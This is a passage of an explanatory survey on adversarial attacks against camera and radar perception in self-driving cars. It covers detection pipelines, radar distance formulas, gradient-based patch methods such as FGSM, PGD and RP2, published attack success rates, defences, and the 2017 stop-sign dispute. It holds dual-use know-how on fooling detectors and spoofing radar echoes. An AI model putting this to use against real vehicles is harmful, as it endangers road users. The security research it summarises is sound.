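# Attacks on Camera and Radar Perception in Self-Driving Vehicles

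## How cameras and radar perceive the road, and what an attacker can change

A self-driving car steers using a description of its surroundings that software updates from sensor data many times a second. Cameras and radar supply much of that data, both in driverless taxis and in the driver-assistance functions of ordinary cars, such as collision warning. An attack on perception deliberately changes what those sensors measure to make the description wrong. The description may then omit a pedestrian or include a car where the road is empty. The attacker does not need to break into the car's computers, because a pattern stuck to a road sign or a transmitter at the roadside can be enough.

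Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, lists 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 LiDAR units for its sixth-generation system (Waymo, 2024). LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. According to Waymo (2026), cameras interpret traffic-light colours and road signs, while radar tracks the distance, velocity and size of objects in all light and weather. The company says LiDAR and radar back up the cameras when rain, grime or ice limits their view, but this does not establish whether the backup would also work against a deliberate attack.

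### From sensor to steering

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous robot's work as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. A self-driving car's software divides this loop into smaller steps. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car. Detection software finds the cyclist in the newest frame of raw sensor data. Tracking links this detection to earlier ones, gives the cyclist an identity number and estimates a speed. Prediction estimates where the cyclist may go next. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the car, and control converts them into steering, acceleration and braking commands. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a separate module for each of the perception steps, as described in its *Perception component design* documentation.

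The modules run at different rates, and each uses the latest output available instead of waiting for the others. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, the planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times. As Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), each module relies on the output it receives being correct. A detection error can therefore pass from one module to the next and cause a needless stop or a collision.

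An error can also disappear as it passes through the driving software. Autoware uses tracking to keep an object on its list when a detector briefly misses it, which weakens a hiding attack that works only intermittently. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, set out rules for when errors pass from one stage to the next. They rate an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as at most moderately continuous. Under their rules, moderate continuity is enough to disrupt tracking, which can then turn an intermittent error into the steady one needed to cause a prediction error. Prediction may even make the error worse. In their LiDAR example, a false vehicle at medium distance acquires a track and a predicted path close to the car, and the planner brakes hard. The rules rest on expert judgement about published attacks, so they are better for identifying where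 an attack might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

Some systems don't have these separate steps. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes "learned driving" models, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into a path without explicitly detecting lanes or traffic lights. Testers can't measure an attack on such a model by counting missed detections, so they have to examine the path. Autoware's default software is still modular, and most published attacks target modular systems or single parts of them.

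### How a camera frame becomes a list of objects

A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels. A neural network, a program whose internal numbers come from training on labelled pictures, turns the grid into a list of objects. Each entry has a box around the object, a label such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score.

The YOLO family of detectors illustrates the procedure, which *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) applies to road signs. The detector divides the image into a square grid, and each cell proposes a fixed number of boxes. For each box the network outputs a position, a size and an "objectness" value, its estimate that the box holds an object and fits it well. During training, developers can check the fit against a reference box that a person drew; on the road no reference exists, and the software has to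 use the network's own estimate. Each cell also outputs a probability for every possible label. The score of a label is then

score = objectness × label probability

A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains that the software discards most of them with a confidence threshold, then removes duplicate boxes through non-maximum suppression.

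An attacker can hide an object from the detector by pushing its score below the threshold. Suppose a stop sign has an objectness of 0.8 and a label probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.72, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector keeps the sign. If a sticker lowers the objectness to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the detector drops it. In a design that passes on only the surviving boxes, the planner then receives no stop sign at all. A change that leaves objectness alone but shifts the label probability from "stop" to "speed limit" produces a confident misreading, and one that raises the score of an empty patch of wall makes the detector report an object that isn't there. Researchers use these scores to compute such changes.

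Of the two sensors, only the camera can read signs, traffic-light colours and lane markings, because their meaning is conveyed by paint and coloured light. A radar echo from a metal sign gives its distance and how strongly it reflects, which are the same whether the sign reads 30 or 80. A stored map can supply some of the missing information. Autoware's map holds lane areas, and its traffic-light module uses the map together with camera images. For a traffic light, however, a map can give only the location. The current colour has to come from a camera or from a radio message sent by the signal itself, so radar measurements cannot reveal an attack on the camera's reading of the light.

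Even without an attacker, cameras perform poorly in low light. A single picture also contains no direct measurement of distance, so software must estimate it from the image.

### How radar measures distance and speed

Radar works in the dark because it emits its own radio waves. Most automotive radar is FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous-wave) radar, which sends out sweeps of rising frequency, called chirps, and compares them with their echoes. In *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, Texas Instruments engineers Iovescu and Rao (2020) derive the formulas for this type of radar from a chirp that starts at 77 GHz and rises by 4 GHz in 40 microseconds.

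An echo from an object at distance R comes back after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light and the 2 stands for the way out and back. By then the radar is already sending a higher frequency. The gap equals the delay times the slope S of the chirp, and a circuit in the radar outputs exactly this difference, the beat frequency:

f = 2RS/c

If the chirp's slope is 30 MHz per microsecond and a car is 50 metres ahead, the signal travels 100 metres there and back in about a third of a microsecond, and the chirp climbs 10 MHz in that time. The beat frequency is therefore 10 MHz, which the radar's software converts to 50 metres using R = fc/(2S). At this slope, each megahertz of beat frequency corresponds to 5 metres. Attackers can create false echoes because the radar infers distance from frequency alone. A foreign signal that produces a beat of 5 MHz, for example, would register as an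 object at 25 metres.

Several objects produce several tones at once, and a Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, separates them. A wider frequency sweep lets the radar distinguish objects that are closer together. With a 4 GHz sweep, it can separate two objects if their distances from the radar differ by at least 3.75 centimetres.

For speed, the radar compares the echo of one chirp with the echo of the next. In between, a moving object shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, too little to change the beat frequency much. But the wavelength λ is itself only about 4 millimetres, so the small shift visibly turns the phase of the echo, its position within the wave cycle. If the phase changes by Δφ in the time T between chirps, the speed is

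v = λΔφ/(4πT)

If the wavelength is 4 millimetres and chirps are 40 microseconds apart, a phase change of a quarter turn between chirps corresponds to a speed of 12.5 metres per second, or 45 km/h. The object moves half a millimetre in that time. Because phase repeats after a full turn, the radar can distinguish only a limited range of speeds; in this example the formula is unambiguous only below 25 metres per second. Practical radars send a series of chirps and apply a second Fourier transform to separate two objects at the same distance but with different speeds.

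Direction is harder for a radar to measure than distance or speed. The radar estimates it from small phase differences between neighbouring antennas, and Iovescu and Rao show that the estimate is best straight ahead and worsens towards the sides. Nissov and Alexis (2026), in *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation*, add that fewer antennas give coarser angles. A manufacturer can reprogram the chirps to measure distance or speed better, but changing the antenna spacing requires a redesign.

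The radar's software keeps only the echoes that stand out from their surroundings and passes them to the detector as a sparse set of points. In *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review newer radars that also measure height and find that their points are still sparser and less complete than LiDAR's. Radar's advantages are its long range, direct measurement of speed and better resistance to bad weather, though rain and snow still degrade it somewhat. It measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, so it captures almost none of a pedestrian's own movement when they cross straight ahead. Radar is also weak at identifying objects. Researchers train networks to recognise pedestrians and cyclists from radar points, but the few points on each person give little information about their shape.

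Wu and colleagues also list faults that occur without an attacker. Echoes that bounce off several surfaces, clutter, and interference can all produce false or missing returns. Radar engineers are thus familiar with ghost targets, which are objects that appear in radar data although nothing is there. Their filters remove many of these, and an attacker's false echo has to get through the same filters.

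### Sensor fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types by the stage at which they combine the data. "Features" here are the intermediate numbers a network computes when it turns raw data into detected objects.

```
Early:      camera data + radar data → features → objects
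Mid-level:  (camera data → features) + (radar data → features) → objects
Late:       (camera data → objects) + (radar data → objects) → one list
```

An early-fusion design may add radar measurements to the image as if they were another colour channel. Most recent models use mid-level fusion, in which a network learns how much weight to give each sensor's features. Late fusion is the most modular and the easiest to inspect, since each sensor has its own complete list of detected objects and the software pairs entries that overlap enough. These categories are not strict in practice. Zhou and colleagues classify one depth-estimation model as late fusion even though it joins features, because it does so only after processing each sensor's data separately.

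The stage at which a system fuses camera and radar data determines where it could detect an attack. If each sensor first produces its own list of objects, the system can run a cross-sensor consistency check, which tests whether the two sensors' reports of the same scene agree. Someone must still decide what happens when they disagree. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, and engineers set whether each stream may start a new track or only update existing ones. Barring radar from starting tracks would stop a ghost target from becoming a new object, but the tracker would also ignore a real car that only radar has found. Fusion leaves the decision to rules like these or to learned weights, and experiments are needed to show how well they work under attack.

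### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Attackers can aim to corrupt the list in several ways. A hiding attack makes the system miss something that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report something that is not. A misreading attack keeps the object on the list but gives it a wrong label, which may be a specific one the attacker chose or any wrong one. A shifting attack keeps the object on the list but corrupts its position or motion. For example, it may make a tracker's box slide off a car, bend a detected lane line, or make a radar report a false distance or speed. Some researchers, such as Zhou and colleagues, instead measure how far an attack lowers overall accuracy, without singling out any object.

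Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows its inner workings, such as a neural network's structure and weights (the numbers set by training) or the slope and timing of a radar's chirps. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must either observe the system from outside or use a transfer attack, which is computed on a model the attacker does have and then used against the unknown one. Khan and colleagues also describe a grey-box attacker, who may know a network's structure but not its weights. Carmakers do not publish their software, so white-box results on a public model overstate what an outsider could do to a car unless the attack transfers to it.

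An attacker can interfere with camera or radar perception in three ways. The first is to place or alter objects in the scene. For example, an adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to change a model's output when the patch appears in the camera image. The second is to send light, sound or radio signals at the sensor from a distance. Spoofing sends a false signal that the sensor registers as a real measurement, while jamming obscures the real signal with interference. The third is to tamper with the sensor physically, for example by fixing an extra lens in front of a camera, which requires reaching the car and going unnoticed.

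An attack that requires little knowledge of the model may still require unrealistic access to the system. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but they tested the attack by adding blur directly to stored images. Their results apply on the road only to the extent that someone can produce the same blur in a working camera.

### The ladder of tests

How an attack is tested therefore matters as much as the result. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) separates component-level tests, which examine one part such as the detector, from system-level tests, which examine how the whole vehicle drives. Of the 63 works it surveyed, 90.5% tested a component and only 25.4% tested a system in some form; at least ten did both. Khan and colleagues sorted the 48 papers they reviewed by test setting and found real-world testing in 15.

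The most commonly reported result is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect. A trial may be a single frame, one pass of the car or a whole drive, so success rates based on different kinds of trial are not directly comparable. An attack that hides a stop sign in half of all frames may never make a car run the sign, because the tracker needs to receive detections from only some of the remaining frames.

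Tests that are closer to real driving allow fewer trials and less control over conditions. Closed-loop tests are usually run in simulation. In these tests, the system's output steers the car, so its errors affect its later sensor input.

| Kind of test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation on recorded data | Does a given change to the data make the model wrong? | Whether anyone could cause that change at a real sensor |
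| Physical and radio experiments | Does the effect survive distance, viewing angle, weather and real hardware? | Whether later software corrects the error |
| Tests of fused perception | Does a second sensor correct the first? | Whether a remaining error alters the driving |
| Simulation of the whole car | Does the error last long enough to change steering or braking? | How far simulated sensors behave like real ones |
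| Tests on production vehicles | Does a car as sold, with its maker's undisclosed software, react? | Why it reacts, and whether other cars or later software would |
| Records from public roads | Do such errors occur in traffic, by intent or by accident? | Cases that nobody noticed or reported |
| Surveys of the literature | What have researchers tried, and on which sensors? | How dangerous the untried attacks are |

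## Attacks computed on recorded camera and radar data

Researchers can test an attack on stored sensor data by altering the data, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. This is the cheapest way to test an attack because it requires no car, sign or transmitter, so researchers can run thousands of trials for little money. They also control exactly how much the data change.

### How to compute an attack

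Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. An attacker instead leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that value increases slightly. The software that trains networks can also compute this gradient.

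Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, θ the network's weights, y the correct answer, J the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to x. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the same amount ε, the attack budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Cameras usually store a colour value as one of 256 levels, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. *RESBev* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-camera detectors, uses budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 for this method, or one to four levels.

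A linear model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. Let each weight have a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker move each input by 2/255. If every move has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

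150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

The aligned change has almost 400 times the effect of a random change of the same size. A detector that works well despite camera noise may therefore still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation. Many networks divide their inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. In the paper's experiments, an image and its attacked version lay in different regions, and a line in the attack's direction crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The linear model still explains how small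 changes add up, but it does not fully explain why networks fail.

Because of these bends, one long step can miss the best change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many short steps instead, a method called projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The image after t steps is xₜ, α is the step size and L is again the loss. If a colour value differs from the original by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started the method from 100,000 random points around each of five small test images, and for each image it reached similar losses almost every time. They took this as evidence that other gradient attacks would not do much better.

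Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the network's gradient. A black-box attacker who can query the model may make small random changes to the image and keep each one that lowers the score. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one such method in its tests.

### From pixel changes to printable patterns

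Changing every pixel slightly requires access to the image file. An adversarial patch covers only a small area, but the attacker can choose its colours freely. To hide an object, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises the detector's confidence over many recorded images:

minimise over p: the average of Σᵢ rᵢ · cᵢ(A(x, p))

A(x, p) is image x with the patch pasted in, and cᵢ is the detector's confidence at position i. The factor rᵢ is 1 where the target object lies and 0 elsewhere. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of this kind and adds terms that shift the predicted boxes and disturb the rest of the scene. An appearing attack instead raises the confidence at an empty place. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) does this with a 2 by 4 metre poster on the road surface, which makes a detector report a vehicle there.

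A pattern that works in one image often fails when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over such variations while computing the pattern. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves

maximise over x′: E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

The transformation t is a random combination of changes such as rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over these combinations. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns the transformed image the attacker's chosen label, y*. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the weight of that difference. At each step the attacker draws new transformations and changes the pattern in the direction that most improves the objective on average.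 For a hiding patch, the detector's confidence replaces the label probability.

Athalye and colleagues computed changes for 1,000 images, and the model gave the chosen label in 96.4% of randomly transformed views. It did so in 83.4% of views of simulated 3D objects. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with computed surface patterns and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The model gave the turtle its chosen label, rifle, in 82 photographs and the baseball its chosen label, espresso, in 59. A wider range of views generally required a more visible change. The method averages only over variations that the attacker thought to include, which is one reason researchers test printed road signs outdoors.

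### Results on camera detectors

Much of the recent work uses nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each, filmed by six cameras covering all directions around the car. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked the 3D detector FCOS3D with a budget of 5, presumably out of 255. A one-step attack cut its mAP from 0.298 to 0.083, and a ten-step attack cut it to 0.039. On a second detector, one step cut mAP from 0.317 to 0.088, but ten steps cut it only to 0.196. Ten steps should do at least as well as one under the same budget, so the 0.196 probably reflects a badly tuned attack. A detector's score under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, since a better attack may lower it further.

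Any patch covers part of the object, so computed patches also need to be compared with plain or random ones. In rendered street scenes, Li, Liu and colleagues found that the detector YOLOv5 recognised cars with an average precision (mAP for a single class) of 0.998. A patch of random pixels on the car lowered this to 0.243, and a computed patch lowered it to 0.165. Most of the drop therefore did not depend on the computation. When camouflage covered the whole car, however, a random texture left the score at 0.982, while a computed one lowered it to 0.562. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes grey, white and random-noise patches as similar controls.

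Patches work best against the detector the attacker used to compute them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports an mAP of only 0.070 for YOLOv9 on the INRIA image set when attacker and victim use the same detector. An attacker without access to the victim's detector would need a transfer attack, but *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) finds that existing patches transfer poorly to high-resolution driving images. Its remedy includes keeping people at their original size in the larger images. The paper also criticises the field's heavy reliance on mAP, which averages over many objects and so does not show whether the one pedestrian in front of the car disappeared.

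Many newer detectors combine the images from all cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, and locate objects on it. An attack on such a detector may have to work from several cameras at once. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues tried to disrupt the detection of vehicles without touching them. They started with a two-metre cylinder, used 28,130 nuScenes frames to compute a new shape and colours for it, and tested the resulting object on 6,019 other frames. Software inserted the object 10 centimetres from a corner of the target vehicle and hid any part of it that other objects would block. A plain grey cylinder in the same place served as the control.

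| Detector | mAP, original scenes | mAP, grey cylinder | mAP, computed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 |

The grey cylinder accounts for only a small part of each fall, so the computed shape and colours matter, as does placement. When Li, Xiang and colleagues put a single object at a random spot 7 to 27 metres from the car, BEVDet's mAP was 0.300 with the grey cylinder and 0.243 with the computed object. They needed ten computed objects, all in plain view, to bring it down to 0.034. An attacker with one object and no control over where traffic stops would get a result closer to 0.243 than to 0.034.

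Some bird's-eye-view detectors also keep a memory of earlier frames, which may preserve evidence of an object after an attack has suppressed it in the newest frame. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, therefore also computed the gradient through the memory, so that one set of colours on a traffic cone would work across the whole sequence. This suppressed detection of the cone better than leaving the memory out of the gradient. To calculate the attack success rate, they counted each placement of the cone as one trial, which succeeded if the detector's confidence dropped from at least 0.3 to below 0.3.

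Attacks can also corrupt distance estimates. Chen and colleagues altered the image region around the leading vehicle in recorded drives and fed the result to the camera model of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. For vehicles within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimated distance by 0.30 metres on average. The one-step method added 18.34 metres, and an improved version of the repeated method added 34.45 metres, enough to make a leading car 15 metres away appear almost 50 metres away. Beyond 20 metres, the strongest attack added only about 8 metres, probably because a distant vehicle fills fewer pixels.

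### Learned radar models

There has been much less research on attacks against neural networks that process radar data. Even Zhou and colleagues, who examined camera-radar fusion, implemented eight attacks on camera images and only three on radar points. In *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (2025), Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik studied radar alone. They built a network that classifies an object from radar points collected over a few frames, then adapted an existing gradient attack to it. On recorded measurements, the attack sharply reduced the network's performance through changes too small to distinguish from normal data.

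It is doubtful that real echoes could produce such changes. An attacker editing a file can move each point separately, but on the road the attacker has to create a radio signal from which the radar calculates the desired point. Moving a point back by half a metre requires an echo that arrives about 3.3 nanoseconds later, which raises the beat frequency by 0.1 MHz at a chirp slope of 30 MHz per microsecond. The genuine echo still arrives, so the old point may remain beside the new one. The false signal must also produce a plausible speed and come from the right direction, and one transmitter's signal normally arrives from only one direction. Moving several points at once would be harder still.

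Researchers met the same problem with LiDAR. *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (2020) criticises most earlier attacks for moving many points without considering how difficult this would be in practice. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) adds that a real sensor may be unable to produce a given set of points because its lasers fire at fixed angles. Its attack therefore changes the shape of a physical object and calculates the points the object would return. A radar version would have to simulate reflections, including echoes that bounce off several surfaces. Experiments with reflective tiles avoid this simulation by changing the real echo. Until someone connects the computed changes to a real signal, the radar result is evidence about the classifier but provides little evidence about the danger on the road.

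### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. Developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct answer for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ: E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the most harmful change δ within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked data. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise left the error rate at 86% to 90%, which fits the linear example above. Protection was harder on more varied images. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, reached 46% accuracy under their strongest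 attack. They also found that robust networks needed to be considerably larger.

Some reported gains from retraining driving models are large. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), camouflage on vehicles cut BEVFormer's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191, and retraining on camouflaged examples raised it to 0.615. This recovery was measured on the kind of camouflage used in the retraining, and an attacker could compute a new pattern against the retrained model.

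Chen and colleagues found that retraining a model on attacks can make it less accurate in other conditions. After they retrained the OpenPilot model on a mixture of attacks, its average error within 20 metres under the strongest attack fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But with ordinary random noise, the retrained model placed vehicles 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close, whereas the original model's error at that range was 0.14 metres. A car relying on the new estimate might brake for traffic that is still far ahead. Training on a single attack could also leave a model more vulnerable to a different one. A stop-sign detector retrained on physical-style perturbations scored an mAP of 0.41 against the one-step attack, compared with 0.73 for the detector without any defence.

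Other defences clean the image before the detector processes it. Chen and colleagues found that simple filters took about 20 milliseconds per frame but removed only part of the error from strong attacks. Repairing the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, reduced the 34.45-metre error to 4.98 metres but took one to two seconds per image. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres in that time.

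All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certified patch defence gives a mathematical guarantee for any patch up to a stated size. One design makes copies of the image, each with a blank mask in a different position, using enough positions that at least one mask must hide the whole patch. The network then classifies every copy. If it labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, a suitable rule for combining its outputs guarantees that no single patch of that size can change the final label.

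The guarantee requires more computing time because, with 36 mask positions, the network has to process at least 36 copies of each frame. At 10 milliseconds per copy, that takes 360 milliseconds unless the computer processes several at once. The masks may also cover so much of a small or distant object that the network can't recognise it, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to larger patches or to slight changes across the whole image. For detectors, keeping every object found in any masked copy makes hiding attacks harder but lets more false objects through.

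### From stored data to a moving car

Developers can use a weakness found in recorded data, for example to compare two detectors, even if nobody could carry out the attack. A real attacker would have to get the same input into a moving car's sensors. Li, Liu and colleagues call changes to individual pixels infeasible in the physical world. Patches and objects are closer to what an attacker could build, but in these tests software still pastes them into the recordings. In *SABER*, the software placed them using each vehicle's labelled position, and in *AdvMTO*, the cone appeared only in the front camera's images.

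These tests are also open-loop, so they don't measure braking or steering. They can overstate an attack's effect on driving. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle in the next lane may not affect the driving at all. The tests can also understate the effect. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) argue in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that the close connections between perception, planning and control create weaknesses that digital tests of perception alone rarely reveal.

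Tests on recorded data are more informative when they simulate an effect already produced in a real camera. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference causes in camera images. They compared simulated and real interference on 100 pictures at three strengths and found no significant difference in the harm to detectors, though this does not establish that the two are equivalent. They then added the simulated strips to recorded driving images. In clear weather, severe interference cut the mAP of one driving model, YOLOP, from 0.755 to 0.255. Basing the simulation on a real effect makes the distortion more credible, but an attacker would still have to get the interference into the camera of a passing car.

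## Physical tests with printed patterns and signs

The printer, the lighting, the distance and the camera lens all change a printed pattern before its image reaches a model. To test whether an attack still works after these changes, researchers photograph or film the print and run the images through a model on their own computers. In most of these tests, each trial is a single photograph or video frame, and the model's output is not used to steer a vehicle.

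### The dispute of 2017

By 2017, researchers had shown that a slightly altered picture could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They photographed altered stop signs from a range of positions, and the network recognised most of them. Lu and colleagues thought each alteration worked only at certain scales, so an approaching car would misread the sign briefly and then get it right. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

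Two replies followed within weeks. Athalye and colleagues presented their 3D-printed turtle, whose pattern they had computed by averaging over many viewpoints. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers, and published the final version in 2018 as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, robust physical perturbations or RP2, solves

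minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + N(M·δ) + E[J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*)]

Here δ is the change to the sign's colours, and the mask M confines it to where the stickers will go. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the classifier f's loss J for the attacker's chosen label y*, averaged over many pictures x of the sign. T fits the change to the sign's position in each picture. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, so the average covered effects that computed variations alone might leave out.

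Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. They then drove towards it from about 75 metres away at up to 32 km/h and ran the classifier on every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames.

In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues objected that Eykholt's team had cropped the sign out of each frame and resized it before classification. This removes most of the variation in scale, which was the point in dispute. A detector has to find the sign in the whole frame, and two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the stickered signs.

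Eykholt and colleagues then computed new patterns to fool an object detector, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed the stop sign in 72.5% of video frames when a printed poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns, missed the poster-covered sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. These results show that a pattern can fool a detector as the viewpoint moves, although Lu and colleagues were right that the first sticker experiment had not demonstrated this.

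### Longer ranges and signs that are not there

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) worked on both hiding and appearing attacks, using a method that later papers call SIB. An appearing attack has to work both close up and from far away, where the print fills few pixels, so they nested a small pattern for short range inside a large one for long range. They reported attack success rates of up to 92.4% against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

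In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) made the simulated camera more realistic. Their method, known as FTE, adds blur and loss of resolution to the variations it averages over, because a camera in a moving car takes worse pictures than a still one. It also covers more attacker goals: hiding a sign, creating one, and making the detector misread a sign as any wrong sign or as a particular one. They tested it against YOLOv5 at distances of 0 to 30 metres in sunshine, under cloud and at night. Other researchers have since tested RP2, SIB and FTE on production vehicles, where the attacks worked much less generally.

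SIB and FTE adjust individual pixels, which produces noisy patterns that a passer-by might notice. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator instead. They described a traffic sign to the generator but replaced a feature that people rely on, for example putting a ghost where the word "STOP" would be. Their program then adjusted the generator's inputs to reduce

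L = Lₛ + λ · average of max(0, τ − c)²

The value c is the detector's confidence that the picture shows the target sign, and τ is the detector's threshold, so the second term stops raising the confidence once it exceeds the threshold. Lₛ keeps the picture close to the replacement feature, such as the ghost, so that the word does not reappear. In a digital test, the detector took the pictures for a stop sign in 82.2% of trials, but in only 0.9% when Ma and colleagues left out the second term.

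Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from several angles, at distances from 30 metres down to 0. The attack success rate is the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The posters also worked on detectors that were not used to compute them. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, the false stop sign succeeded in 81% to 100% of frames on five of six other detectors. On the sixth, YOLOv4, it succeeded in 64% of frames, but in only 17% between 25 and 30 metres. When Ma and colleagues pasted both kinds of pattern into 1,000 street scenes, SIB transferred much less well. It succeeded in 98.6% of scenes on YOLOv3, the detector used to compute it, but in at most 20.4% on seven others.

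An attack's range matters because a car needs room to react. Braking gently to a stop from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres. In the outdoor comparison, the generated sign worked from 30 metres, but SIB became effective only at about 15 metres, where stopping at the sign would require more than twice that deceleration.

It is less clear how inconspicuous these posters are. Of 121 people who looked at the pictures, 21% saw a real stop sign in the generated attack, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture likely to appear in daily life, though the figure for SIB was lower still, at 12%. A further test with 100 people helps explain the gap between people and detectors. When the generated sign lacked its text, people recognised it as a stop sign in 19% of cases and the detector did in 82%. Without the octagonal shape, the rates were 35% for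 people and 62% for the detector.

### Patches on the edge of a sign

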